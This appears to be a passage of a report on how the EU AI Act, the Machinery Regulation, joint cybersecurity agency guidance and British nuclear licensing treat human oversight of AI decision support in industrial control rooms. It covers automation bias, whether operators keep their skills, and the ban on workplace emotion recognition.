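Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias. The article mentions systems that recommend decisions to people in particular, so it fits the problem operators face with decision support quite well.

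Awareness is a weak safeguard by itself. In the AutoCAMS experiments, warning people that the aid could miss faults helped much less than giving them practice with an aid that missed some. A provider could claim to have promoted awareness by putting a notice about automation bias on the screen, even if the notice did little to help operators catch errors.

Regulators could argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires a provider to show that trained operators reject wrong advice in realistic conditions. But the article specifies no test, no acceptable rate of missed errors and no interval for retesting, so it doesn't clearly require this.

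Oversight measures can be built into the product, or the provider can specify measures for the user to carry out. The second option makes the absence of Article 26 from the list for machinery more important. A manufacturer might specify monthly practice without the AI, but the delegated acts need not require the factory to schedule it.

### Control rooms for energy and water

Annex III of the AI Act still classifies AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, but the 2026 amendment postponed the main duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For these systems, Article 14 will bind the provider directly and Article 26 will bind the utility. An AI safety component in an oil refinery or chemical plant does not fall into this category merely because an accident there could be severe.

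Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amendment, sets out the new test. AI that a company uses only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience does not qualify, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever its supplier calls it.

Suppose a gas network buys an adaptive screen that its supplier describes as user assistance. If a low-pressure alarm appears only on that screen, a failure that hides the alarm could endanger people, so the software is probably a safety component. If a separate fixed display also shows the alarm, a failure of the adaptive screen may only slow the operator down. Keeping essential readings outside the software's control might therefore reduce both the danger and the legal burden. ITPro's *European Commission opens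 public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* describes draft guidance with practical examples of how to classify systems.

Older systems may avoid these duties for years. Under the 2026 regulation, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model, so a utility could install a new copy in 2029 without triggering the duties if the supplier had sold the first one in 2027 and had not significantly changed the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

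A duty that already applies more widely requires providers and organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking account of staff members' training and the setting where they use the system. The amended rule explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A course on how the advice panel works could satisfy the duty even if nobody checked whether operators could run the process without the panel.

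### Monitoring a tired or inattentive operator

An interface that responds to an operator's condition has to measure it, and the AI Act restricts some ways of measuring it. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban applies to employers as well as suppliers, and the 2026 amendment did not change it.

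The Act's recitals class pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions, and give the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. A system that warned a control-room operator who was falling asleep would therefore fall outside the ban.

Attention is harder to classify, because the Act does not list it on either side. Software that reports that an operator has not looked at the separator's level for an hour is recording where they looked. Concluding from the operator's face that they are bored or frustrated is much closer to inferring an emotion, even if the software uses the same camera.

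Stress is the most difficult case for adaptive interfaces because body signals like those in the INCLUSIVE trials are ambiguous. A product that uses them might count as mental workload measurement or as emotion recognition, depending on what its supplier says it detects. The supplier could argue that the purpose is safety, but under the Commission's guidelines the safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The guidelines aren't binding, but an employer would take a risk by ignoring them.

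A system that qualifies for the exception will still have to meet the requirements on oversight from December 2027, because Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk category. Data protection law also applies. An interface that adapts to the state of the process avoids most of these problems because it needs no data about the operator's body.

### Official guidance on keeping skills

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The guidance addresses loss of skill much more directly than the European laws do. The agencies warn that relying on AI can erode operators' skills and recommend that organisations maintain the competence to run equipment manually. The studies of refresher training support that advice, particularly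 for rare procedures.

The guidance also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. A model could still explain an alarm and leave the operator to decide what to do. But if the operator accepts its diagnosis without checking, the model has in effect made the decision. Models have become more capable since the agencies wrote this, but operators may see less reason to check a model that makes fewer mistakes. The guidance is voluntary, so a plant does not break the law merely by ignoring it.

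Nuclear regulators can ask for more evidence because they supervise the whole plant, not only the equipment sold to it. Under the Safety Assessment Principles of ONR, the British nuclear regulator, inspectors should expect designs that depend as little as possible on human action to keep or restore a safe state. Where a design does depend on people, the company running the plant should justify how it has divided safety actions between them and the equipment. The principles are guidance, but a nuclear site licence requires the company to maintain safety cases and train its staff.

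### Who has to show that oversight works

| Text | Whom it binds, and from when | Evidence that operators catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers, from 20 January 2027 | No specific test, but a risk assessment that covers foreseeable human error |
| Delegated acts for machinery | Manufacturers, by 2 August 2028 | Depends on the wording |
| AI Act, Article 14, for energy and water | Providers, from 2 December 2027 | Oversight must be effective, but there is no set test |
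| AI Act, Article 26, for energy and water | Utilities, from 2 December 2027 | Competent and trained people, but no required success rate |
| AI literacy duty | Providers and users, already in force | None |
| Joint agency guidance | Nobody | None that is compulsory |
| British nuclear licensing | Companies running nuclear sites, already in force | A justified safety case where safety depends on people |

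For ordinary machinery, the strongest basis for demanding proof is a rule in the Machinery Regulation that does not mention AI. It requires manufacturers to design control systems so that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". Decades of experiments on automation bias have shown that people sometimes accept wrong advice from automated systems, so a manufacturer could hardly claim that an operator's doing so was unforeseeable.

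If accepting that advice could cause an injury, the manufacturer would need to change the design or add protection that works without the operator. A warning in the manual would be a poor substitute, because the regulation puts safer design and protective measures ahead of information about remaining risks. But the rule applies to the machine's control system, so it may not cover an advice program that a plant buys separately and runs on another computer.
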